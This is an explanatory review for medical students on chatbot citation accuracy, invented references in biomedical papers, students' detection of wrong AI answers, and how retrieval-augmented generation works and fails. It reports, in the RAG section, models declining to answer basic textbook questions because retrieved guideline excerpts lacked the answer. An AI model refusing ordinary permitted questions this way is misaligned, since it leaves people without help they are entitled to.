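When a chatbot searches for papers before answering, the titles and author names it finds become part of the text from which the model generates its answer. The model can then copy a reference instead of composing one. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 references from OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot that works this way, and confirmed none as invented.

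General chatbots with search also invent very few references, but they make other mistakes. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study by Shin and colleagues in which three models wrote 270 cardiology reviews with search on. The share of faulty references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the faults, or fewer than two in every thousand references, were pure inventions. In 77% of the faults, the PMID belonged to a different article. A wrong PMID is an error of detail and does not show whether the intended paper supported the text, although Yesil Science presents these faults as papers cited for claims they never made.

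| Source | Systems tested | Search | Invented references | References with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | Off | 28.3% | 55.0% |
| De Caro and colleagues | Four free chatbots | Default settings | 11.6% | 32.6% |
| Yesil Science, on Shin and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash | On | Under 0.2% | 11.5–29.6% |
| Lotan and colleagues | OpenEvidence | On | None confirmed | Three attribution errors in 4,979 |

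The two results for Grok suggest that search matters more than the model's age. De Caro and colleagues could trace all 82 articles that the older Grok-2 supplied. One of its lists contained only papers from 2026, so it must have been searching. The newer Grok-4, with search off, invented half its references. The two tests used different topics and languages, but the gap is very large.

Web search doesn't always prevent a model from inventing references. Perplexity is built around web search, yet De Caro and colleagues could not trace 8 of the 27 articles it supplied. A model can compose a reference from memory if the search finds too little.

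Search does much less to prevent unsupported claims. The model may still add a detail from its training, or apply a finding to patients unlike those in the study, and then cite the page it found. Developers can require the system, through its prompt, to cite a source for every statement, but the source may not support the statement. Lotan and colleagues did not test whether OpenEvidence's references supported its claims.

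### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, developed a method called SourceCheckup to measure support. The team, based mainly at Stanford University, took 1,200 web pages from the Mayo Clinic, the physicians' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five models answered the questions and listed their sources. SourceCheckup then processed each answer in three steps:

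1. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements. For example, one sentence gave the rate of iron-overload disease among people with a certain genetic variant as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women. This becomes two statements, one for each sex.
2. A program fetches the text of every web page that the answer cites, and records which links fail.
3. GPT-4 compares every statement with every page and judges whether the page supports it. Three statements and two pages make six comparisons. A statement passes if at least one page supports it.

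Three doctors checked 284 of these comparisons. GPT-4's verdicts matched the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

In answers collected in January 2024, about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with web search had no support in any page it cited. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The models without search did worse, and only 40% to 70% of their links opened.

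An unsupported statement can still be true. In another example from Stanford HAI, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic machines, which send current in both directions and need less energy. However, American Heart Association guidelines have long recommended 360 joules for monophasic machines, so the statement was correct even though its source did not support it. The 30% is therefore not a rate of medical errors. It may also understate how often a particular citation fails to support its sentence, because a statement passed if any page cited in the answer supported it, even one attached to a different sentence.

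The 30% figure is nearly three years old and covers a single model. The closest thing to an update is *Med-V1*, in which Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) at the US National Library of Medicine trained a small model to judge whether an article supports a claim. They used it to check answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 under seven instructions for citing sources. GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o, but its hallucination rate was similar. The citation instructions strongly affected the rate, so a result under one format may not hold under another. In OpenAI's test on difficult health conversations, by contrast, GPT-5 made far fewer errors than GPT-4o. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but they suggest a model can become more accurate without becoming better at citing.

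It is also hard to judge whether an article supports a claim. Jin and colleagues had three people with biomedical training rate 100 pairs of claims and articles on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement. The three raters' individual ratings matched the consensus they later reached for only 54, 57 and 69 of the pairs, respectively. Many articles support only part of a claim, and readers can reasonably differ over how much support is enough.

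### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references get past authors, reviewers and editors. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* (2026) carries the opening of an audit that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 that matched no existing publication. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference. For 2025 the figure was one in 458, and by early 2026 (up to mid-February) it had reached one in 277.

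Review articles, which students often read first, had a rate of fake references 57% higher than other papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). In one 2025 surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in a large archive of biomedical papers were hallucinated by August 2025, based on how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before chatbots. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers, much higher than the 51.3 per 10,000 that the *Lancet* audit found in late 2025.

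Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* team checked only references with a PMID. A paper that doesn't exist has no PMID of its own, so many invented references would never have entered the audit. Zhao and colleagues inferred the total from a trend and did not confirm each case. The true figure is probably well above the *Lancet* count. Both studies found a steep rise, but neither proves that chatbots caused all of it, since companies that sell fraudulent papers also invent references.

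The audits did not cover coursework, but Zhao and colleagues found that papers with hallucinated references had senior authors with fewer earlier publications than comparable papers had, which suggests that inexperience increases the risk. Experts also miss invented references. Topaz said in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that an AI tool had inserted one into a commentary he wrote. He missed it when he checked the references, and a journal editor queried it.

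References were also unreliable before chatbots. CIDRAP cites systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. Jin and colleagues also found that some citations in clinical practice guidelines did not support the claims attached to them. A reference copied from a published paper therefore needs the same check as one from a chatbot.

Software can do part of the checking. Shin and colleagues tested an LLM-based checker on 270 references, and it caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones while wrongly flagging about three of the other 208. Students without such a tool can check references by hand.

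### Checking one reference

The first two steps below follow De Caro and colleagues' procedure. The other two check whether the cited paper has been retracted and whether it supports the claim; their scoring included neither check.

1. Enter the DOI or PMID in PubMed. If it leads nowhere, or to a different paper, search PubMed and Google Scholar for the exact title and the authors' names. Look for the paper itself or its abstract, because Google Scholar also lists works that it knows only from other papers' references.
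2. Compare the title, authors, journal, year and identifier with the official record, and correct any that differ.
3. Look for a retraction notice on the PubMed record and the journal's page, then search for the title in the Retraction Watch Database, a free list of retracted papers.
4. Find the passage that supports the sentence. Check that it concerns the same kind of patient, the same treatment and the same outcome, and that the result points the same way.

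A paper that none of these searches finds may still exist, for example in a small journal that the databases don't cover. But a student shouldn't cite it without being able to read it. References from a chatbot with search usually pass the first step, so a student who is short of time will often learn the most from the last step. Checking a whole answer takes a longer, five-step method, because some statements have no reference.

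This example is invented, including the paper, its authors and its journal. A student reads in a chatbot's answer that taking the diuretic furosemide twice a day instead of once reduces hospital admissions in heart failure. The answer cites Harrow and Lindqvist, "Once-daily or twice-daily furosemide in chronic heart failure", *Northern Journal of Heart Medicine*, 2021, and gives a PMID.

The PMID leads to a paper on knee surgery, but the cited article may still exist, because chatbots often attach wrong numbers to real papers. The student searches for the title and finds the article. Its record gives a different PMID and the year 2019, so the student corrects both. Neither the record nor the journal's page has a retraction notice, and the Retraction Watch Database has no entry for the paper.

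The abstract describes a four-week trial that measured body weight and ankle swelling in 120 patients. It doesn't mention hospital admissions, so the student opens the full text through the university library and finds that the trial did not count them. The paper is real, but it can't support the claim about admissions. That claim may still be true. The student can look for a study that counted admissions, or report only what this trial found about weight and swelling.

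## How well students spot false answers, and what missed errors do to them

Few students have time to check every statement in a chatbot's answer, so most depend on noticing when something looks wrong. In two studies that measured this ability, learners did only a little better than chance.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 ten old exam questions with five options each, and it answered five of the questions incorrectly. In January 2024, about eight weeks before their exams, final-year students at Imperial College London voted during a revision lecture on whether each answer was correct and then gave a reason. The analysis covers the 148 students who consented.

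For each question, Waldock and colleagues calculated the percentage of students who judged the answer correctly. The median across the ten questions was 61%, compared with the 50% that guessing at random would give on average. The median fell to 56% when they excluded students whose reasons were vague or inaccurate.

At least one later paper, *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, misreports the 56% as students' accuracy after specific training in evaluating LLM output. Waldock and colleagues did not test any training. They asked which parts of the medical course had helped, and 72% of the comments on official teaching named the pathology module or interactive case-based sessions, but these were opinions about ordinary teaching. The 56% is also not a share of students, although the paper's own discussion treats it as one. It is a median across ten questions, so it doesn't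 show how many students can judge LLM answers reliably.

The students were better at catching GPT-3.5's errors than at recognising its right answers. On average, 71% of them spotted a wrong answer and 57% accepted a right one. Fatigue may explain part of this gap. The response rate fell from 98% to 59% as the questions went on, and students judged the answers most accurately on the two questions with the highest response rates. GPT-3.5 had got both of those questions wrong.

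Trainee doctors in China were far less suspicious. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, gave GPT-4o 386 questions from a general practice exam and asked it to explain each answer in detail. Senior GPs found errors in 87 of the responses and sorted them into three types:

- a right answer with a flawed explanation, such as one with a calculation error (13 responses);
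- a wrong answer with an explanation that contradicts the facts;
- a wrong answer with a correct explanation, as if the model described the signs of heart failure accurately and then chose pneumonia.

The test used GPT-4o's own mistakes, which makes it more realistic than one with planted errors. GP trainees at four hospitals judged randomly selected responses, half right and half wrong. They worked in group sessions so they could not look anything up. Zhou and colleagues collected 142 questionnaires but excluded five "with all correct answers". If those five trainees had perfect scores, excluding them lowered the average by less than two points.

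| Study | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldock and colleagues, final-year students | 57% | 71% | 61% (median) |
| Zhou and colleagues, GP trainees | 86% | 26% | 55% |

The trainees accepted nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. They also read GPT-4o's detailed explanations, which may have made its wrong answers more convincing. But the two groups also differed in country, exam and model, so the comparison can't show whether the explanations had this effect.

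Low accuracy can come from accepting too much or from being unable to tell good answers from bad. Zhou and colleagues separated the two with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted).

Here z converts a share into a distance from 50% on a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones has a d′ of 0. The trainees' mean was 0.39. Under the usual assumptions, someone with that score who favoured neither "correct" nor "incorrect" would be right only about 58% of the time. Greater suspicion alone would therefore have raised the trainees' accuracy by about three percentage points, so their main difficulty was telling right answers from wrong ones.

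Results also varied with the difficulty of the question. Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions into four levels, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 89.3% on knowledge, 86.6% on comprehension, 77.1% on application and 30.4% on evaluation. The trainees' accuracy in judging its answers also fell with each level, but their d′ tended to rise.

Both can happen if harder levels contain more wrong answers. A trainee who accepts 86% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones judges 56% of answers correctly when half are wrong, but only 44% when seven in ten are wrong. Accepting most answers therefore hurts accuracy most where the model makes the most errors. The trainees judged answers to the exam's clinical cases more strictly than those in the other sections, but their accuracy and d′ were lower on these cases.

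Both studies asked people to look for errors, and half the answers in each were wrong. A student at home isn't told to look for errors and sees fewer of them. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the student judges them as Zhou's trainees did. The student would accept seven of the wrong answers and reject the other three, along with about 13 of the 90 right ones. Most of the rejected answers would be correct, so the student's doubt is a poor guide to which answers need checking.

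### What a false explanation does to a student's answer

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested how false explanations affect students. They randomly assigned 111 medical students, who had finished their foundation courses but had not started their main clinical rotations, to three groups of 37. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. One group had no explanations, another read correct AI-generated explanations, and the third read misleading ones of similar length and format. The misleading explanations were plausible and often drew false conclusions from accurate premises.

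Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, reports the results from an early, unedited version of the paper.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Mean confidence (3-point scale) | Share of wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
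| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Misleading explanations reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 64%. Students who read them got about two of the 25 questions right, compared with about five for students given no explanations.

However, students would average five out of 25 by guessing if each question had five options, as such questions usually do. A quarter of their wrong answers would also fall on any given wrong option, which matches the 25% in the table. The students without explanations probably knew very little about the answers, so the misleading explanations mostly led the others to miss questions they would otherwise have guessed correctly.

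A better measure of the explanations' effect is how often students chose the wrong option they promoted. That option made up about 64% of all answers in the misleading group, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. For the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students chose the promoted option, compared with 18% without an explanation. For the less persuasive ones, the figures were 42% and 23%.

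The change in confidence may matter more than the score, because students who feel sure of an answer, unlike those who know they are guessing, have no reason to look it up. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those who read misleading ones were about equally confident either way.

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The harm is clear, but the lack of benefit is odd. If misleading explanations could steer 64% of answers to the wrong option, correct ones should have steered many more than 23% to the right one. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to an option than the misleading ones did.

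Other experiments have found that correct AI help improves performance. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students each worked through three cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 77.5% of the time when they could use both ChatGPT-4o and traditional resources, and 32.4% with traditional resources alone.

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which explanations from an LLM raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even with bad advice. On these figures, the explanations would help laypeople on average if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time.

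Teng and colleagues used explanations that were either entirely correct or entirely misleading, to make any effect easier to detect. They acknowledge that this may overstate the effect of ordinary chatbot answers, which often mix true and false statements. Their students were also all juniors from one region.

### Automation bias and fluent errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the user follows bad advice, for example by choosing a diagnosis because a false explanation supports it. In an error of omission, the user overlooks a problem because the machine did not mention it. For example, a student may not think of a tear in the aorta if a chatbot's list of possible causes of chest pain leaves it out.

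Checking a model's advice takes time and changes nothing when the advice is right, so users gradually check less. As models improve, users have less reason to check, and the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* (Wei and Wang, 2026) cites research on medical decision support in which automation improved overall performance but also made users more likely to accept wrong advice.

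Teng's trial is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears, because most of the students seem to have had no answer of their own before they saw the machine's. The clearest case of automation bias is someone who would have answered correctly alone but changes their mind because of the machine. For someone who would otherwise guess, following an explanation is reasonable unless there is some sign that it is false. People who know the subject can check the advice against what they know, but this doesn't protect them completely. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which even physicians with AI training reasoned worse after receiving flawed advice.

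People relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Once a student has a diagnosis in mind, they may read later findings as support for it and stop looking for alternatives.

Fluency makes a wrong answer harder to question. People who explain a disease clearly, with the right terms and in a logical order, have usually studied it, but clarity is a much weaker sign of knowledge in an LLM. Wei and Wang argue that inexperienced learners may mistake fluent language for medical accuracy.

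A true statement can also make a false one beside it more believable. Suppose an answer about a pregnant woman with diabetes and high blood pressure begins by stating that ACE inhibitors, a common group of blood pressure drugs, protect the kidneys in diabetes. The student remembers this from a lecture. The answer then recommends an ACE inhibitor for this patient, which is dangerous because these drugs can harm the fetus. The student is more inclined to believe the recommendation because the statement before it matched the lecture.

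Trusting an explanation after confirming one statement in it would often be sensible with a human teacher, since someone who gets one point right probably knows the subject. It works less well with an LLM because the statements a student can confirm from memory are usually common facts, which models tend to get right. Confirming them is little evidence that the model is also right about a rare exception or an exact threshold, where models make more errors. The misleading explanations in Teng's trial combined true premises with false conclusions, but the trial did not compare them with explanations that were false throughout. It is therefore plausible that confirming one statement leads students to trust the rest, but the trial did not test this directly.

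A correct answer to a practice question can make a false explanation seem credible. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 312 questions correctly but gave flawed explanations for 13 of them. *Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology* warns that an explanation may present every step in a chain of causes as equally well established. The student can then learn a misleading picture of the whole mechanism.

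### Learning from ChatGPT's feedback

Students normally read answers of mixed quality, so a trial with ordinary chatbot output gives a better idea of the overall effect on learning. Çiçek, Ülker and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT versus expert feedback on clinical reasoning questions*, randomly assigned 129 first-year medical students to feedback from experts or from ChatGPT. Over five days, the students took three practice tests on urinary tract infections and received feedback on each. They then took a clinical decision test, marked out of 120, and another ten days later. The researchers disclosed the use of AI only afterwards.

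| Feedback | Students | Mean score straight after | Mean score ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 65 | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 74.7 | 76.0 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but this does not prove that the two kinds of feedback were equally good. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval for the first difference of about −2.5 to 10 points out of 120, where positive values favour the experts. A 10-point advantage would be worth having. *The influence of ChatGPT on medical student learning*, a systematic review (Tan and colleagues, 2026), describes ChatGPT's explanations as "not inferior" to expert feedback on this kind of test, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

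The experts' feedback was clearly better for complicated infections (P < 0.001). Çiçek and colleagues attribute this to a lack of nuance in ChatGPT's explanations of harder cases. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that both GPT-4o and its readers did worst on the hardest material. An average over easy and hard cases can therefore hide a loss on the hard ones, where students most need help.

This result is compatible with Teng's because Çiçek and colleagues tested ChatGPT's feedback with whatever errors it contained, while Teng and colleagues tested explanations that were all misleading. If most of ChatGPT's feedback was sound, a few harmful explanations would have had little effect on the overall mean. But the trial had no group without feedback, so it can't show how much students learned from either kind of feedback.

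### Critical thinking over months

Some educators worry more about a general decline in students' thinking than about particular false beliefs. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, found the opposite pattern in 372 senior students at three Chinese medical universities. The students answered questionnaires at the start, middle and end of 12 months of supervised hospital rotations. Unlike the chatbots most students study with, the tools they used were software that reads medical images and a system that suggests diagnoses from patient records.

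On seven-point scales, mean critical thinking rose from 4.23 to 4.78 and mean AI literacy from 3.45 to 5.67. The study had no comparison group, and a year on the wards might have raised the students' critical thinking anyway. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at differences between students. Those who reported using the AI tools more at the start tended to report better critical thinking six months later, after allowing for their earlier scores. They also reported higher AI literacy, which predicted better critical thinking at the end.

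Students rated themselves on all three scales. For critical thinking, they rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I systematically evaluate the evidence before reaching diagnostic conclusions". Their answers show how they see themselves, which may differ from how they reason about a patient. The AI use scale also included questions on how critically students evaluated the AI's recommendations. Students who describe themselves as critical thinkers will score higher on both scales, so some of the association comes from the wording of the questions.

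Measuring the same students three times helps show what came first, but it can't rule out other causes. A conscientious student may try more of the hospital's tools and also develop better judgement, without either causing the other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against assuming similar benefits without supervision. On a ward, a senior doctor can point out when the AI is wrong, but a student at home usually has no one to do so.

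Wei and Wang surveyed 648 students in China's Zhejiang province three times in 2026. Students who depended more on generative AI, meaning they habitually handed over thinking they could do themselves, reported weaker critical thinking and less flexible diagnostic thinking. The association with critical thinking was weaker, though still present, in students who rated their AI literacy highly.

These findings do not contradict those of Yang and colleagues, because a student can use AI often without depending on it. They have similar weaknesses, though. Wei and Wang did not measure critical thinking at the start, and students who already find reasoning difficult may turn to AI more. Students again rated themselves on every outcome.

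Self-ratings are especially doubtful here because false explanations can raise confidence, so a student who has absorbed several errors may still give themselves a high score. The two surveys show that students who describe their AI use as active and critical also tend to describe themselves as good thinkers, while those who describe themselves as dependent tend not to. Testing whether AI changed their thinking would require randomly assigning its use and having someone else mark a reasoning test.

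### Scores, lasting knowledge and patients

Researchers have measured the effect on test scores more directly than the other possible harms. In Teng's trial, students did worse on the questions for which they had misleading explanations, which shows that the explanations changed their answers during the test. The result does not show that the students still believed the false statements a week later.

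The ten-day test by Çiçek and colleagues comes closer to measuring lasting knowledge, but it compared two sources of feedback and did not check whether specific errors in the feedback reappeared in students' later answers. A direct test would give some students an explanation with a known error and others a correct version, then test both groups weeks later without a chatbot. The later test would include a new vignette that students would misjudge if they held the false belief. The trials by Teng and by Çiçek cannot show how often such errors persist.

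None of these studies measured harm to patients. The students and trainees in the experiments answered exam questions or worked on written cases. Yang's students helped care for real patients, but the researchers collected questionnaires and did not record the students' diagnoses or the patients' outcomes.

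## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where it fails

Students who judge chatbot answers only a little better than chance would be safer with chatbots that made fewer errors. The usual way to try to reduce errors is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds passages in a chosen collection of documents, called the corpus, and gives them to the model to answer from. The corpus can be millions of research papers, a set of guidelines or the notes for one course. A chatbot that searches the web works in much the same way, with the web as its corpus.

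In principle, RAG can reduce false statements about facts that were rare in the training text or that changed after training ended. It less obviously helps with faulty reasoning, since a model can draw the wrong conclusion from a good passage.

### From lecture notes to an answer

If the staff of a neuroscience course want a chatbot that answers from their own lectures, they first choose the documents it will search, which determines what it can find.

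A program then cuts the documents into passages, because a whole lecture covers too many topics to match one question well. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, used passages of 250 tokens, each repeating the last 50 tokens of the previous one so that nothing was lost where the text was cut. A short passage matches a narrow question better but may leave out necessary context. For example, a sentence that begins "This drug" is of little use if the drug's name is in the previous passage.

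Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Pawlik and Deniziak's vectors had 768 numbers each, but two numbers per vector are enough to show the arithmetic.

A student asks, "How many glial cells does the human brain have for each neuron?" (Glial cells support and protect neurons.) The same embedding model turns the question into the vector (3, 4). The corpus holds three passages from invented lectures.

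| Passage | Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2008 | The human brain has about ten glial cells for each neuron. | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| B, 2025 | Cell counts give about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells, so glia do not outnumber neurons. | (12, 5) | 0.86 |
| C, 2025 | Astrocytes, one kind of glial cell, take up glutamate at synapses. | (1, 0) | 0.60 |

The last column is the cosine similarity between the question's vector q and the passage's vector p:

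cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, and each length is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared numbers. For passage A this gives (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. For passage B it gives (3×12 + 4×5) / (5×13) = 56/65, or about 0.86. B has the longest vector, but dividing by the lengths means that only direction affects the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

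Passage A ranks first, although it is wrong. The lectures are invented, but the correction is real. Ten glia to every neuron was the standard figure for decades, until direct counts found roughly equal numbers. A ranks above B because its wording nearly matches the question's, whereas B gives two totals and calls most of the glia "other cells". The formula does not include a passage's date or whether it is true.

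The program now passes the top k passages to the model, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. If k is 2, the model receives A and B as part of the text it continues. A good answer would give a ratio of about one to one, cite B and mention that the 2008 lecture is out of date. If no passage contains the answer, the model should reply that the course material doesn't cover the question.

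Many systems refine the ranking. Some combine cosine similarity with an older method that matches exact words, which helps with drug names. Pawlik and Deniziak retrieved 15 passages and had a second, small model pick the best five. The system in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) has an LLM read a list of guideline sections with summaries and choose up to six, so the choice can at least depend on more than similar wording.

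### Four ways the example can fail

Suppose another student asks for the ratio in the cerebellum, which is a gap in the corpus because the lectures don't give it. The retriever still returns its highest-ranked passages, probably including A and B because they are about glia and neurons. The model may then give the figure for the whole brain, which is wrong for the cerebellum, where neurons far outnumber glia. A minimum similarity score would not reliably prevent this, because a passage can be very similar to a question without answering it.

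Instructing a model to refuse when the retrieved text lacks an answer can also stop it from answering basic questions. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, two models with access to guideline excerpts sometimes declined to answer because the excerpts lacked the information. One of these questions was which cells HIV mainly infects, which is in any textbook. Overall, retrieval slightly lowered both models' scores. When those questions were excluded, retrieval improved the smaller model's answers to complex questions but still made its answers to simple ones worse.

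An outdated passage is harder to catch. If k is 1, the model receives only A, answers "about ten" and cites the 2008 lecture. The lecture exists and supports the claim, so a student who checks it will become more confident in a false answer. Whoever maintains the corpus is best placed to prevent this, by removing the old lecture or at least showing its date.

The model can also ignore a relevant passage. Given both A and B, it may still answer "about ten", either because A comes first or because its training text repeated that figure many times. Pawlik and Deniziak describe a related problem, "knowledge override", in which what a model learned in training overrides the retrieved passages.

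Finally, the model can claim more than the passage it cites supports. It might cite B for the statement that every brain region has about as many glia as neurons, but B covers only the brain as a whole, and the ratio varies widely between regions.

Two measures describe how well the search itself has done:

precision = relevant passages retrieved / all passages retrieved

recall = relevant passages retrieved / all relevant passages in the corpus

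Only B is relevant, because only B supports the right answer. With k = 1, precision and recall are both 0. With k = 2, precision is 50% and recall is 100%. With k = 3, recall stays at 100% but precision falls to 33%. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also gives the model more irrelevant ones that could mislead it.

### What eighteen medical experts found

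Most studies of medical RAG score only the final answer, so they can't show which step went wrong. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is the large exception. Its Yale-led team is separate from the Kim and colleagues who wrote the hallucination taxonomy. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval, and eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements on the resulting 800 answers. Half the questions came from real patients on an online consultation platform, and half were in the style of the US licensing exam.

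After surveying 29 earlier papers, the Yale team chose a set-up meant to be typical. The corpus combined PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls, a collection of review articles for exam preparation. The retriever was the one those papers used most often, and it supplied 16 passages per question.

Each question had a reference answer, divided into the points that a correct reply must contain. The experts called a passage relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one of these points. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, with 28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam questions, whose long case histories may have made the search harder. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages supported only a third of the required points.

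This definition is strict, since a passage that gives useful background but supports no essential point counts as irrelevant. It is still probably right for the purpose, because a passage that doesn't support the answer can't ground it.

The models then often cited irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones among those they had. On average, GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per question. Precision, the share of cited passages that were relevant, was 41% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama. Recall, the share of relevant passages that were cited, was 49% for GPT-4o and only 28% for Llama. Both models also added references that were not among the passages. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's, and the team could not trace 77% of Llama's additions.

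The answers got slightly worse with retrieval.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of factual errors, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers free of factual errors, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |
| Change in the share of statements that were true | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Change in the share of essential points covered | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

GPT-4o's loss was larger for whole answers, at six percentage points (12 of 200 answers), because one false statement was enough to fail an answer. The smaller changes could easily be chance, and the experts agreed only moderately on whether statements were true. The results are therefore better evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help than that it does serious harm.

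Retrieval helped when it supplied good passages, but it supplied too few of them. When the model cited a passage that supported an essential point, retrieval raised GPT-4o's coverage of such points from 68.2% to 71.7%, and Llama's from 50.5% to 56.9%. When no passage supported the point, Llama's coverage fell from 51.3% to 44.8%, because it left out points it would have included if it had answered from memory.

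Llama's accuracy also fell more than GPT-4o's when the cited passage was irrelevant. Of Llama's statements that cited a relevant passage, 93.8% were true, compared with 85.5% of those that cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%.

Some individual errors match the failures in the glia example. One patient asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time. Several retrieved studies used 400 mg as a standard single dose, and GPT-4o answered that 400 mg was the safest dose, although none of the studies had set out to show this. GPT-4o alone judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal, but with retrieval it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not fit the case. When someone asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search returned passages about the DC Comics character Poison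 Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the plant.

### Fixes that helped

Kim, Sohn and colleagues tried two additions to the standard pipeline. The first was a filter that discards irrelevant passages before they reach the model. Off-the-shelf models filtered poorly, so the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' labels for 3,200 passages. Even then, 41% of the passages it kept were irrelevant, and it discarded a third of the relevant ones.

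The second addition was to rewrite the question. The model first drafts an answer and then searches with the draft, which often resembles the right passage more than the question does. In the glia example, a draft that mentioned 86 billion neurons would move passage B up the ranking. On a set of exam questions, the trained filter accepted 32% of the passages retrieved this way, up from 13%. But a wrong draft can make retrieval worse. One that began "There are ten glial cells for each neuron" would increase passage A's lead.

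The two additions were reliable only when combined. With both, Llama scored up to 12.0 points higher than it did without retrieval on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and up to 8.2 points higher on the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets, but did not improve on three easier sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93%. These are the best results from six values of k, so a developer who has to fix k in advance should expect somewhat smaller gains.

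### The cardiology and urology studies

Retrieval did much better with a small corpus that suited the questions. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions from a bank that US cardiologists use to prepare for their board exam. The corpus held 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus papers. Each model rewrote the question before the search and then received up to 15 passages.

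All 14 models scored higher with retrieval, nine of them significantly so. Some of the results were:

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | No |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | Yes |

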